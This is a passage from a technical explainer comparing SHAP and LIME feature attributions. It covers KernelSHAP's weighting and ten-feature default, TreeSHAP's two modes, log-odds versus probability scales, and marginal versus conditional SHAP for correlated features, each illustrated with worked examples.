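where s is the number of features present and C(m, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition with one or nine features present has a weight of 0.1, and one with five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours copies that resemble the instance, whereas this one gives equal weight to copies in which almost everything has changed.

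The formula divides by zero when no features or all features are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, describes how KernelSHAP replaces these two cases with fixed constraints. The intercept must equal the base value, and the intercept plus all the scores must equal the prediction. Local accuracy therefore holds even if the algorithm has sampled so few coalitions that the individual scores are badly wrong, so checking that the scores add up doesn't reveal sampling error.

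When the regression includes every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values, even if the linear fit is poor. In the three-feature example, it returns 11.5, 7 and 2.5, although the fitted line misses all six intermediate outputs by 1.5 to 4 points. For instance, the line gives 31.5% for missed payments alone, while the model's average output is 28%. A poor fit matters more when the algorithm samples coalitions. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that the estimates of all the regression-based methods they tested got worse as the linear fit got worse.

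For a model with m features, the SHAP library evaluates 2m + 2,048 coalitions by default, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. For 40 features, it evaluates 2,128 out of about a trillion. With 100 background rows, explaining one applicant then takes over 200,000 runs of the model.

### Zeros from the ten-feature default

By default, KernelSHAP also limits how many features can have a nonzero score. Since version 0.47.0 (March 2025), it first selects the ten strongest features by regularised regression, then estimates scores only for those and gives all others exactly zero. SHAP's documentation records this change, but the release notes for 0.47.0 don't list it. The notes for the 0.53.0 release candidate don't list any change to this default.

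This can distort the nonzero scores as well, because they must still add up to the whole gap between the base value and the prediction. Suppose a model adds up forty features, and each raises the prediction by 0.5, for a total of 20. The correct score for every feature is +0.5, but the default returns thirty zeros and ten scores that average +2, four times too large. Real models rarely depend on their features so evenly, so the distortion will usually be smaller.

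Before version 0.47.0, the default could set scores to zero only when the library had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. The same code can therefore produce different scores after an upgrade. Even with 11 features, where the budget covers every coalition, the new default sets at least one score to zero. A reviewer who sees exactly ten nonzero KernelSHAP scores should ask for a rerun with the limit set to the full number of features, because until then a zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

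### Two sets of scores for one tree model

TreeSHAP calculates exact scores for decision trees and tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost models. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the splits that lead to it, so the algorithm can work through the leaves without listing every coalition. The scores are exact for a given value function, and TreeSHAP offers a choice of two.

In background-data mode, which the library calls "interventional", TreeSHAP fills in absent features with values from background rows. In path-dependent mode, it needs no background data. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

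Suppose a tree splits on income first and looks at debts only if income is low. It was trained on 100 applicants:

| | High debts | Low debts |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40 applicants, risk 60% | 10 applicants, risk 20% |
| High income | 10 applicants, risk 10% | 40 applicants, risk 10% |

The mean prediction is 31%. The applicant being explained has a low income and high debts, so the prediction is 60%. The two modes give different values for only one coalition, the one in which income is known and debts are not. Path-dependent mode follows the low-income branch, where 80% of the training applicants had high debts, and gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%. Background-data mode draws debts from all 100 applicants, half of whom have high debts, and gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40%. With only debts known, both modes give 35%.

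Now rewrite the tree so that it splits on debts first and then on income, without changing the prediction for anyone:

| Mode | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income split first | +23 | +6 |
| Path-dependent, debts split first | +9.5 | +19.5 |
| Background data, either tree | +17 | +12 |

The path-dependent ranking reverses even though the two trees compute the same function of income and debts. Path-dependent mode accounts for the link between the two features only when the tree splits on the known feature first. Some of this effect may average out in an ensemble of hundreds of trees with different split orders, but the scores still partly depend on how the training algorithm arranged the splits. In background-data mode, the scores depend only on the model's predictions and the background rows.

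Many analysts never choose between the modes. By default, according to SHAP's documentation, the library uses background data if the user supplies any and path-dependent mode otherwise. shapiq defaults to path-dependent mode, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calls the most widely used variant. Path-dependent mode is convenient because the running time of background-data mode grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000. SHAP also has a faster "approximate" option that considers only one order of features, but it loses the consistency property and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

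### Faster and more accurate estimators

Much recent work on SHAP aims to get closer to the exact scores with fewer runs of the model. KernelSHAP usually favours very small and very large coalitions when it samples. Musco and Witter's version, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. They proved that the number of coalitions it needs for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

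In their tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with ten coalitions per feature, its typical error was about 12% of the overall size of the scores, compared with 15% for the library's version. KernelSHAP without the library's refinements had an error of about 34%, so those refinements reduced the error more than the new sampling rule did. The main refinement is paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with the coalition of all the features it leaves out.

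Fumagalli and colleagues proved that Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's output and its complement's, which explains why pairs help. In the three-feature example, missed payments alone gave 28%, and the complement, debts and income together, gave 26%. Raising both outputs by 10 points would leave all three scores unchanged. Paired sampling removes this common part of the outputs. The group's estimator, OddSHAP, also fits a more flexible model to the differences alone. With about 100 coalitions per feature, it had the best average rank among eleven estimators on eight problems.

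Other estimators replace KernelSHAP's linear function with one that can match the model more closely. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition outputs, calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then uses the trees' remaining errors to correct the result. With 40 coalitions per feature, its average error was about 1% of the overall size of the scores, compared with about 3% for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was more accurate when far fewer coalitions were sampled.

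Choosing each coalition based on earlier results can save still more runs, but deciding which one to try next takes time. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. Its method now beats the best non-adaptive estimators for the same total computing time if one evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For tree models, Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm is 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and shapiq uses it for path-dependent scores.

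These results suggest that sampling error need not be a serious problem for a table with a few dozen features. An error of 1% or 3% is small compared with the difference between +23 and +17 that came from the choice of TreeSHAP mode. No estimator can reduce that difference, because each one estimates the scores defined by the value function it is given. Sampling error is still large when there are thousands of features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared estimates with exact scores for text classifiers with 5,000 features. KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically 10% to 43% of that text's largest score, depending on the dataset, which is enough to change the ranking of many words.

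### Log-odds and probabilities

A classifier's output can be a probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 12% has log-odds of about −2. SHAP scores add up on whichever scale the explainer uses, and features can rank differently on the two scales.

For example, a model might add up log-odds from missed payments and debts and give an applicant a 50% risk. Everyone in the background data has fewer missed payments, which makes their log-odds 2 lower than the applicant's. Half of them have the same level of debt as the applicant, and the other half have so little debt that their log-odds are lower by another 5.

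| | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −4.5 | 6.0% | −2.75 |
| Missed payments | +2.0 | +28.7 points | +1.8 |
| Debts | +2.5 | +15.3 points | +0.9 |
| Prediction | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Debts rank first in log-odds but a distant second in probability. An increase in log-odds from −7 to −2 is large, but it raises the probability only from 0.1% to 12%. Features therefore get large log-odds scores for moving predictions among very small risks, which a lender may not care about.

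The last column comes from KernelSHAP's "logit" option, which averages the probabilities over the background data and then converts the average to log-odds. Its scores are also in log-odds, but missed payments rank first. Two charts of the same model can therefore show different features as most important, even if both are correctly labelled "log-odds".

By default, SHAP's tree explainer returns scores in log-odds for XGBoost classifiers and in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. It can explain an XGBoost model's probabilities only in background-data mode. KernelSHAP explains the output of whatever function the user passes in, and converts it only if the user requests it. An analyst can't convert log-odds scores to percentage points one by one, because the effect of a +2 score on the probability depends on the starting probability. Converting the base value doesn't give the mean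 prediction either. In this example, the base value of −4.5 converts to a probability of 1.1%, but the mean prediction is 6.0%. To get scores in probabilities, the analyst has to rerun the explainer on the probability scale.

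## Why the two methods score the same prediction differently

SHAP and LIME usually give features different scores for the same prediction, even on the same output scale. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a linear model to the complex model's outputs, so their scores differ because of a few choices in how they run that regression. Two models small enough to work through by hand show how much these choices matter.

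### One regression, different choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe methods of this kind by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. SHAP and LIME both examine the prediction for one instance. To summarise it, KernelSHAP and LIME both look for an intercept b₀ and one score bᵢ per feature that minimise

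Σ weight(S) × (v(S) − b₀ − Σ bᵢ)² + penalty

The outer sum runs over coalitions S, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and v is the value function. The methods differ in their weights, whether the linear model has to match the prediction exactly, whether they bin numerical features, and how they drop weak features. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the weights and the binning the two key differences.

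With default settings on tabular data, LIME is less local than KernelSHAP, even though LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the instance and KernelSHAP gives more to coalitions that are almost full or almost empty. In a model with ten features, one of them income, Shapley's rule gives equal weight to every possible number of other features present. The effect of income when the other nine features keep the applicant's values therefore gets a tenth of the weight in the average. LIME's score is also an average of comparisons, between copies with and without the applicant's income bin. At the default width, the comparisons in which the other nine features all stay in the applicant's bins get less than 1/100,000 of the weight.

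KernelSHAP also forces its line to match the base value and the prediction, which LIME doesn't. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) leaves KernelSHAP out of its comparison of linear explanations because Lundberg and Lee chose the weights to make the regression return Shapley values, not to make the line predict well near the instance. A poor fit is therefore a warning about LIME scores but not necessarily about KernelSHAP's.

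Both libraries return at most ten nonzero scores by default, but dropping features is more harmful in KernelSHAP because the remaining scores must still add up to the same total. In the earlier example of forty equal features, this requirement raised the ten remaining scores from +0.5 to +2. LIME has no such requirement and switches features on and off independently, so on the same ones and zeros it would leave the ten scores at about +0.5.

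### A score that changes sign

A model that Lundberg and Lee used in 2017 illustrates the effect of the weights. It gives a patient a sickness score of 2 for having both fever and cough, 5 for having exactly one of them, and 0 for having neither. The prediction to explain is for a patient with both.

In this model, fever adds 5 points if the patient has no cough and subtracts 3 if the patient has one. Using a patient with neither symptom as the baseline, SHAP averages these two effects and gives fever a score of +1. Cough also gets +1, so the scores add up to 2.

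For LIME, suppose that all four combinations of symptoms are equally frequent among the copies and that each removed symptom multiplies a copy's weight by r. The −3 comes from comparing the patient (weight 1) with a copy that has only a cough (weight r). The +5 comes from comparing a copy with only a fever (weight r) with a copy that has neither symptom (weight r²). The second comparison therefore counts r times as much as the first, and the score for each symptom is

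(1 × (−3) + r × 5) / (1 + r) = (5r − 3) / (1 + r)

| | Score for each symptom | Line's output, neither symptom | Line's output, both symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, r = 0.25 | −1.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| LIME, r = 0.6 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| LIME, r = 0.64 (default width) | +0.13 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| LIME, r = 1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| SHAP | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| The model itself | | 0 | 2 |

When r is small, the regression mostly reflects what happens when this patient loses one symptom. That raises the sickness score from 2 to 5, so each symptom gets a negative importance score. As r grows, the copy with neither symptom counts for more, which pushes these scores up because having one symptom is worse than having none. At r = 0.6 the two effects cancel and fever gets a score of zero, even though it changes the model's output by 3 or 5 points in every case.

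The default value of r follows from the width in *lime tabular*, which is 0.75√2 for two features. The slightly larger width that Garreau and von Luxburg give would raise r to 0.72 and the score to +0.34. The default is so close to the point where the sign changes that a modest change in the width can reverse the explanation.

LIME's scores equal SHAP's at r = 1, but only because the model has two features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that several known scoring rules each correspond to a particular set of regression weights, and that LIME's exponential weights are a heuristic. One of these rules is the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effects over all coalitions of the other features, weighting each coalition equally. LIME's regression returns this value at r = 1 if all masks are equally frequent. With three or more features, the Banzhaf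 value can differ from the Shapley value. If a fraud model adds 12 points only when three conditions all hold, SHAP gives each condition 4 points. Equal weighting gives each condition 3 points, so the scores add up to 9 instead of 12.

Even for the same model and patient, the sign also depends on which other patients are used for comparison. The LIME library samples each category as often as it appears in the training data, so the +0.13 applies only if half the patients in that data have a fever and half have a cough. If a tenth have each symptom, most copies lack the other symptom, the +5 dominates, and the default score rises to about +3.8. SHAP's +1 is no more stable, because it depends on using a healthy patient as the background data. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the background data, the base value is 3 and each symptom gets −0.5.

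### What the user studies settle

In two cases, including the sickness model, Lundberg and Lee found that people divide credit much as SHAP does. This doesn't show that SHAP's score is right, because they asked people to divide a total between two symptoms that play identical roles, which makes 1 point each the obvious answer. If they had asked whether this patient would score lower without the cough, the correct answer would have been no, which fits LIME's negative score at a small r better than SHAP's +1.

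Later studies used the same kind of question. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because of a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP, but the question had already given respondents the starting point and the total. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) asked 33 people about four simple models and obtained twelve agreed allocations, all matching the Shapley-based methods. That is decent evidence that Shapley's rule fits how people share out credit in small examples, but it doesn't establish whether sharing out credit is the right task.

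Intuitive scores also don't necessarily help people work better. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested whether SHAP explanations improved people's performance at judging alerts and found no significant effect. But the study was too small to rule one out, as its 95% interval runs from roughly halving the odds of success to multiplying them by 2.6.

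### Three sets of scores for one linear model

In the sickness model, the scores differed because of interactions, but scores can also differ for a model that has none. Let f = 3a + b, where a and b are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is then 0. For an instance with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the prediction is 2.3.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Question that the scores answer |
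|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.3 | 2 | How far does this value, compared with an average one, move the prediction away from the average prediction? |
| LIME without bins | 3 | 1 | How much does the output rise when the feature rises by one standard deviation? |
| Default LIME | 1.3 | 1.7 | How much higher is the average output when the feature is in this quarter of the data than when it is in the other three? |

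SHAP's scores are the coefficients times the distances from the mean: 3 × 0.1 and 1 × 2. LIME without bins returns the coefficients themselves, because both standard deviations are 1. Default LIME uses the bin-contrast formula. The value a = 0.1 falls in the third quarter of the data, whose mean is 0.32, while the other three quarters average −0.11. The gap of 0.43 times the coefficient of 3 gives 1.3. The value b = 2 falls in the top quarter, whose mean is 1.27 against −0.42 for the rest, which gives 1.7. (The way the library draws values within each bin makes the second score about 1.8.)

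SHAP ranks b far ahead of a, and LIME without bins does the reverse. Both rankings are correct. The prediction is high because b is unusually large, which SHAP measures, but a small change to a would shift the prediction more than the same change to b, which is what LIME without bins measures. If a fell from 0.1 to −0.1, its SHAP score would go from +0.3 to −0.3 and its default LIME score from +1.3 to −1.3, while its score from LIME without bins, the slope, would stay at 3.

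The scores differ here because LIME's tabular version replaces and encodes the features differently than SHAP does. The regression weights don't cause the difference. If LIME removed features by setting them to their mean of zero, a linear surrogate would match the model perfectly and return 0.3 and 2 with any weights.

Rescaling the scores removes their units, but SHAP and LIME scores still mean different things. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared KernelSHAP with LIME on a census dataset, using SHAP scores in units of probability and LIME slopes per standard deviation. Because the raw sizes weren't comparable, Patel divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores. In the linear example, the same rescaling makes *a*'s share of the total 13% with SHAP, 75% with LIME without bins and 43% with default LIME. Patel used the rescaled scores to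 compare how much each method's output moved after a change to the data. That use is easier to defend than reading the shares as three estimates of one quantity. Patel had to turn off LIME's binning because the experiment tested the effect of binning age, which default LIME would have binned from the start.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe SHAP scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). They point out that there may be no real case with the average prediction. In the sickness model, for example, the average over the four combinations is 3, but a patient can only score 0, 2 or 5. People who ask for an explanation often have another comparison in mind, such as with an applicant who got the loan.

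Kumar and colleagues also illustrate the earlier warning that a positive score doesn't mean a higher value would raise the prediction. They use f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x again standard normal and an instance at x = 1. The average prediction is 0 and this one is 2, so x gets a SHAP score of +2. But the instance is at the top of the curve, so moving x in either direction lowers the prediction. LIME without bins doesn't show this either. Its copies centre on the data's mean of 0, where the curve is still rising, and at the default width it returns a slope of about +0.7, although the true slope at the instance is zero.

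### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements with a general framework called local function approximation. The user picks a class G of simple models, a neighbourhood (a distribution of altered copies around the instance) and a loss that measures the gap between two models. The explanation is the member of G with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. The loss must be valid, meaning it averages zero only if the two models agree on every copy.

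Eight well-known methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, fit this description. Both fit a linear model by minimizing squared error on copies of the input with some features switched off, and they differ only in how they weight those copies. The result applies to versions of the methods that switch a feature off by setting it to zero, but not to LIME's default treatment of tables, which uses quartile bins.

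Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model in G can achieve over all possible inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the loss between f and g at x)

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss that any explanation in G can achieve. Han and colleagues prove this by finding the input where g* does worst and drawing a line to it from the instance. The copies along that line form the second neighbourhood. The largest loss there equals the worst loss of g* anywhere, which can't be smaller than d(f, G).

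The same limit applies to the sickness model, where any additive formula for fever and cough misses at least one of the four combinations by 2 points or more. SHAP's line is exact when both symptoms or neither are present, but misses the two single-symptom cases by 4 points. LIME's line at r = 1 misses all four cases by 2 points.

The theorem shows less than its name suggests. It requires a valid loss, and it isn't useful when the complex model belongs to G, since d(f, G) is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The second neighbourhood may also lie far from any input a reviewer cares about. So the theorem doesn't show that all explanations are equally good. Once someone fixes the neighbourhood and the loss, the framework defines a best one. The theorem also can't explain the disagreement over f = 3a + b, because that model is linear.

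Han and colleagues use a separate test for linear models, checking whether a method recovers the model's coefficients. They trained a linear regression on World Health Organization data about life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions. Gradient methods, which measure the model's slope at or near the instance, returned the coefficients, while LIME and KernelSHAP returned the coefficients multiplied by the feature values. Han and colleagues count this as a failure and recommend gradient methods for continuous data. That advice is right for someone who wants slopes, but explaining why a prediction differs from a reference requires the multiplication, because the answer depends on how far each feature is from its reference value.

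Their last experiment shows that the choice of neighbourhood can decide which method scores better. For a neural network trained on the same data, they altered the features each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient methods did best. A published claim that one method is more accurate than another may therefore depend on whether the test alters the inputs in the same way as the winning method.

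For a table of numerical features, SHAP and the two versions of LIME differ as follows. The SHAP column refers to marginal SHAP.

| | SHAP | Default LIME | LIME without bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Units of the model's output | Units of the model's output | Units of output per standard deviation of the feature |
| Meaning of zero | The feature's added effects average zero, because the model ignores it, its value is typical or its effects cancel | The average output in this bin equals the average in the other bins | The fitted line is flat for this feature |
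| Sum of the scores | The prediction minus the base value | No fixed total | No fixed total |
| Region covered | Mixtures of the instance and background rows, from one feature replaced to all of them | Nearly the whole range of the training data | A broad region centred between the data's mean and the instance, usually nearer the mean |
| Comparison point | The average prediction over the background data | The feature's other bins | A value one standard deviation lower |
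| Scores for a and b in f = 3a + b | 0.3 and 2 | 1.3 and 1.7 | 3 and 1 |

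## What correlated features do to the scores

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as conditional SHAP, in which absent features take values that fit the present ones. Because such values are hard to work out for real data, they approximated it with marginal SHAP, which treats the features as independent, and most software does the same. The two versions give the same scores when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the scores can differ in size, rank and sign, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which version is better.

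### Two value functions

Let x_S be the instance's values for the features in coalition S, X a random row of the data, and X_rest that row's values for the absent features. Marginal SHAP uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

and conditional SHAP uses

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a coalition contains only the age of a 19-year-old applicant. Marginal SHAP averages the model's predictions over the job histories of all applicants, including those with thirty years in one job. Conditional SHAP averages over the job histories of 19-year-olds only. Both methods then combine the coalition values using Shapley's formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent.

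Default LIME ignores correlation more thoroughly than marginal SHAP does because it draws every feature separately, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. For example, two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99 fall in different quartiles in about 12% of real rows, but in 75% of LIME's copies.

For linear models, the SHAP library offers both value functions. According to SHAP's documentation, the "interventional" setting gives marginal scores, while the "correlation_dependent" setting shares credit among correlated features. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* adds that the second setting assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. An analyst can therefore get two different sets of exact scores for the same linear model by changing one argument.

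### A feature that the model never reads

An example model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns the first, so f = x₁. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The instance being explained has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Its prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so its SHAP scores must add up to 1.

Conditional SHAP needs the expected value of x₁ when only x₂ is known. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the general formula for normally distributed features. Here it reduces to the correlation times the known value, which is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

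| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In marginal SHAP, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their scores are 1 and 0. In conditional SHAP, x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first, which leaves 0.1 for x₁. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and leaves nothing for x₂. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0.55 and x₂ a score of 0.45, even though the model doesn't use x₂. Default LIME gives x₁ a score of about 1.8 and x₂ a score of zero, as it does for any unused feature.

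A conditional score also depends on the value of the unused feature. For an instance with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the prediction is still 1, but the scores become 0.775 and 0.225. Two applicants can therefore have the same values for every feature the model uses and get the same prediction, but receive different explanations.

Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst explains the model using x₁ alone, x₁ gets a score of 1. Adding x₂ reduces that to 0.55, and adding nine exact copies of x₁ instead would reduce it to 0.1. The same thing happened in the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, where body mass index, which the model didn't use, received some of the credit for columns that it did use. Readers of conditional scores therefore need to know which columns the analyst included, even those that the model ignores.

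### Models that predict almost alike

If we raise the correlation to 0.99, the two features become near-duplicates, such as a customer's balance on the first and second day of the month. The gap between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a model that returns x₁, one that returns x₂ and one that returns their average would give nearly the same prediction for every real row. All four models below predict exactly 1 for the instance (1, 1). Each cell gives the score for x₁, then x₂.

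| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Default LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 | 1.8, 0 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.495, 0.505 | 0, 1.8 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3, −2 | 0.525, 0.475 | 5.5, −3.7 |

The marginal scores for the first three models differ in everything but their sum, while the conditional scores split almost evenly every time. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) state in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that, in general, conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data, because it never evaluates them anywhere else. Marginal SHAP can give such models different explanations because it also evaluates them on combinations of feature values that the data don't contain.

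The fourth model's output differs a little more from the others, typically by 0.28 from the first, and its score for x₂ changes sign depending on the method. The marginal score is −2, which correctly reflects that raising x₂ alone would lower the output. The conditional score is +0.475, because a row with a high x₂ almost always has a high x₁ too, and so a high prediction. Conditional SHAP can therefore give a positive score to a feature with a negative coefficient without any error, though a reviewer who sees this may suspect a bug.

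The even split is useful for some jobs and not for others. Suppose a bank retrains its model every month, and the training algorithm happens to pick x₁ in March and x₂ in April. Marginal scores would move all the credit from x₁ to x₂, although the predictions had barely changed. Conditional scores would stay the same. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the data feed for x₂ breaks needs the marginal scores, because they show that the April model relies on x₂ and would fail, while the March model would be unaffected.

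### The causal case for marginal SHAP

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal shortcut is right and the conditional definition is wrong. The paper distinguishes an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. An applicant's age may influence their income, or both may depend on something else, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. To measure the effect of some inputs, one therefore sets them to the instance's values and lets the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, the average output is then E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ], where "do" means setting a value rather than observing it. This equals marginal SHAP's value function.

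In the example f = x₁, observing that x₂ is 1 means that x₁ is probably high too. This is why x₂ gets 0.9 in the conditional column, although the output depends only on x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 inside the program doesn't change the output. This argument doesn't require knowing how age and income affect each other in reality, which is a considerable advantage because analysts rarely know that.

The experiments that accompany the argument add little to it. Janzing and colleagues explained linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct score. Marginal SHAP came much closer to this score than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model, that product is the formula for marginal SHAP, so conditional SHAP could only have matched it if the features had been independent.

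Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional SHAP because it gives credit to features that the model ignores. Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well. Shapley's properties allow this because they guarantee a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the value of a coalition. An unused feature can change that value by carrying information about the features the model uses.

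They also found that conditional scores can become identical for all features when the data are sparse. The simplest way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the predictions for all rows that share the known values. When measurements are precise, often no other row shares them. In the f = x₁ example, the instance itself may be the only row with x₂ exactly equal to 1, so the estimated expectation given x₂ alone is 1 instead of 0.9. Both features then get 0.5, and they would even if they were unrelated. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features received identical scores. The flaw is in this estimator, not the definition, but any practical version of conditional SHAP has to estimate these expectations somehow.

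Another of their objections, that conditional scores violate linearity, is weaker because the apparent violation comes from changing the list of features. Linearity requires the scores for the sum of two models to equal the sums of the scores for each. In their example, one model returns y² and the other returns x, and the score for y in the combined model, 13.25, isn't the sum of its separate scores, 22.5 and 0. But they explained each separate model using only the one feature it reads, and the combined model using both. If one lists both features every time, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25.

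### Inputs that real data never contain

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on off-data inputs, which are combinations of values that real data would hardly ever contain. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, when only x₁ is present, the gap between the features in about 80% of the copies is more than three times its standard deviation in real data.

Training does little to constrain how a model behaves on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the explanation method blacks out pixels to represent missing features, this tendency will affect the explanation of a real picture of a dog.

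The same thing can happen in a table. Suppose a model returns x₁, but adds 5 whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1. At a correlation of 0.99, a gap that large is seven standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would practically never affect a real prediction. For the instance (1, 1), the rule applies to half the copies in which only x₁ is present and to 2% of those in which only x₂ is present. Marginal SHAP therefore gives x₁ a score of 2.2 and x₂ −1.2, compared with 1 and 0 without the rule. Conditional SHAP gives 0.505 and 0.495 with or without the rule.

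Janzing and colleagues' argument still applies here, because 2.2 and −1.2 correctly describe how the program responds when someone sets its inputs separately. But most of this response is to combinations of inputs that no real person has. This objection is weaker for a purely linear model, which applies the same formula to those combinations as to real ones. Flexible models such as neural networks can behave erratically on them, and Frye and colleagues consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal SHAP.

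Their best evidence is an experiment on outlier detection. They generated 10,000 rows, each with twenty features. In an ordinary row, all twenty values lie close to the same hidden number, which is either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five values lie close to the other number. A tree-based detector identified every outlier. A good explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

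Marginal SHAP did badly because it created its own outliers. If a few ordinary features keep the instance's values and the rest come from a background row with the opposite hidden number, the copy looks like an outlier even without the five unusual values. The researchers judged correctness by how they generated the data, not by either definition of SHAP, so this test is fairer than most in the dispute. It is also close to a worst case for marginal SHAP, because the detector is built to flag broken correlations and marginal SHAP breaks them in nearly every copy. The problem would be smaller for a credit model that mostly adds up separate effects.

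The simulations by Aas and colleagues have the opposite bias to those of Janzing and colleagues, because they took exact conditional SHAP scores as the truth and measured how close various methods came. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all the conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten features from a skewed distribution, its average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional estimator. TreeSHAP, which they expected to account for some of the dependence, had an error of 1.181. These results show that marginal SHAP approximates conditional SHAP poorly, but they can't show that a reviewer should want conditional SHAP.

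Aas and colleagues show that the choice between conditional SHAP and KernelSHAP matters in practice. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity. The two methods agreed closely on features that were almost independent of the rest, but disagreed strongly on features such as the maximum balance of the checking account, which correlates with many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows which result is right for this customer, but a bank that had to explain its decision would have given opposite reasons depending on the method it used.

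### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues think that both sides are right, but about different questions, and they tested this with one example for the model and one for the data. The model example was a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP score, then reset up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because resetting a feature to its mean in such a model lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal score. The result is still useful for choosing which inputs to change in order to change the output. However, real applicants can't always change one input without changing others, and neither ranking takes that into account.

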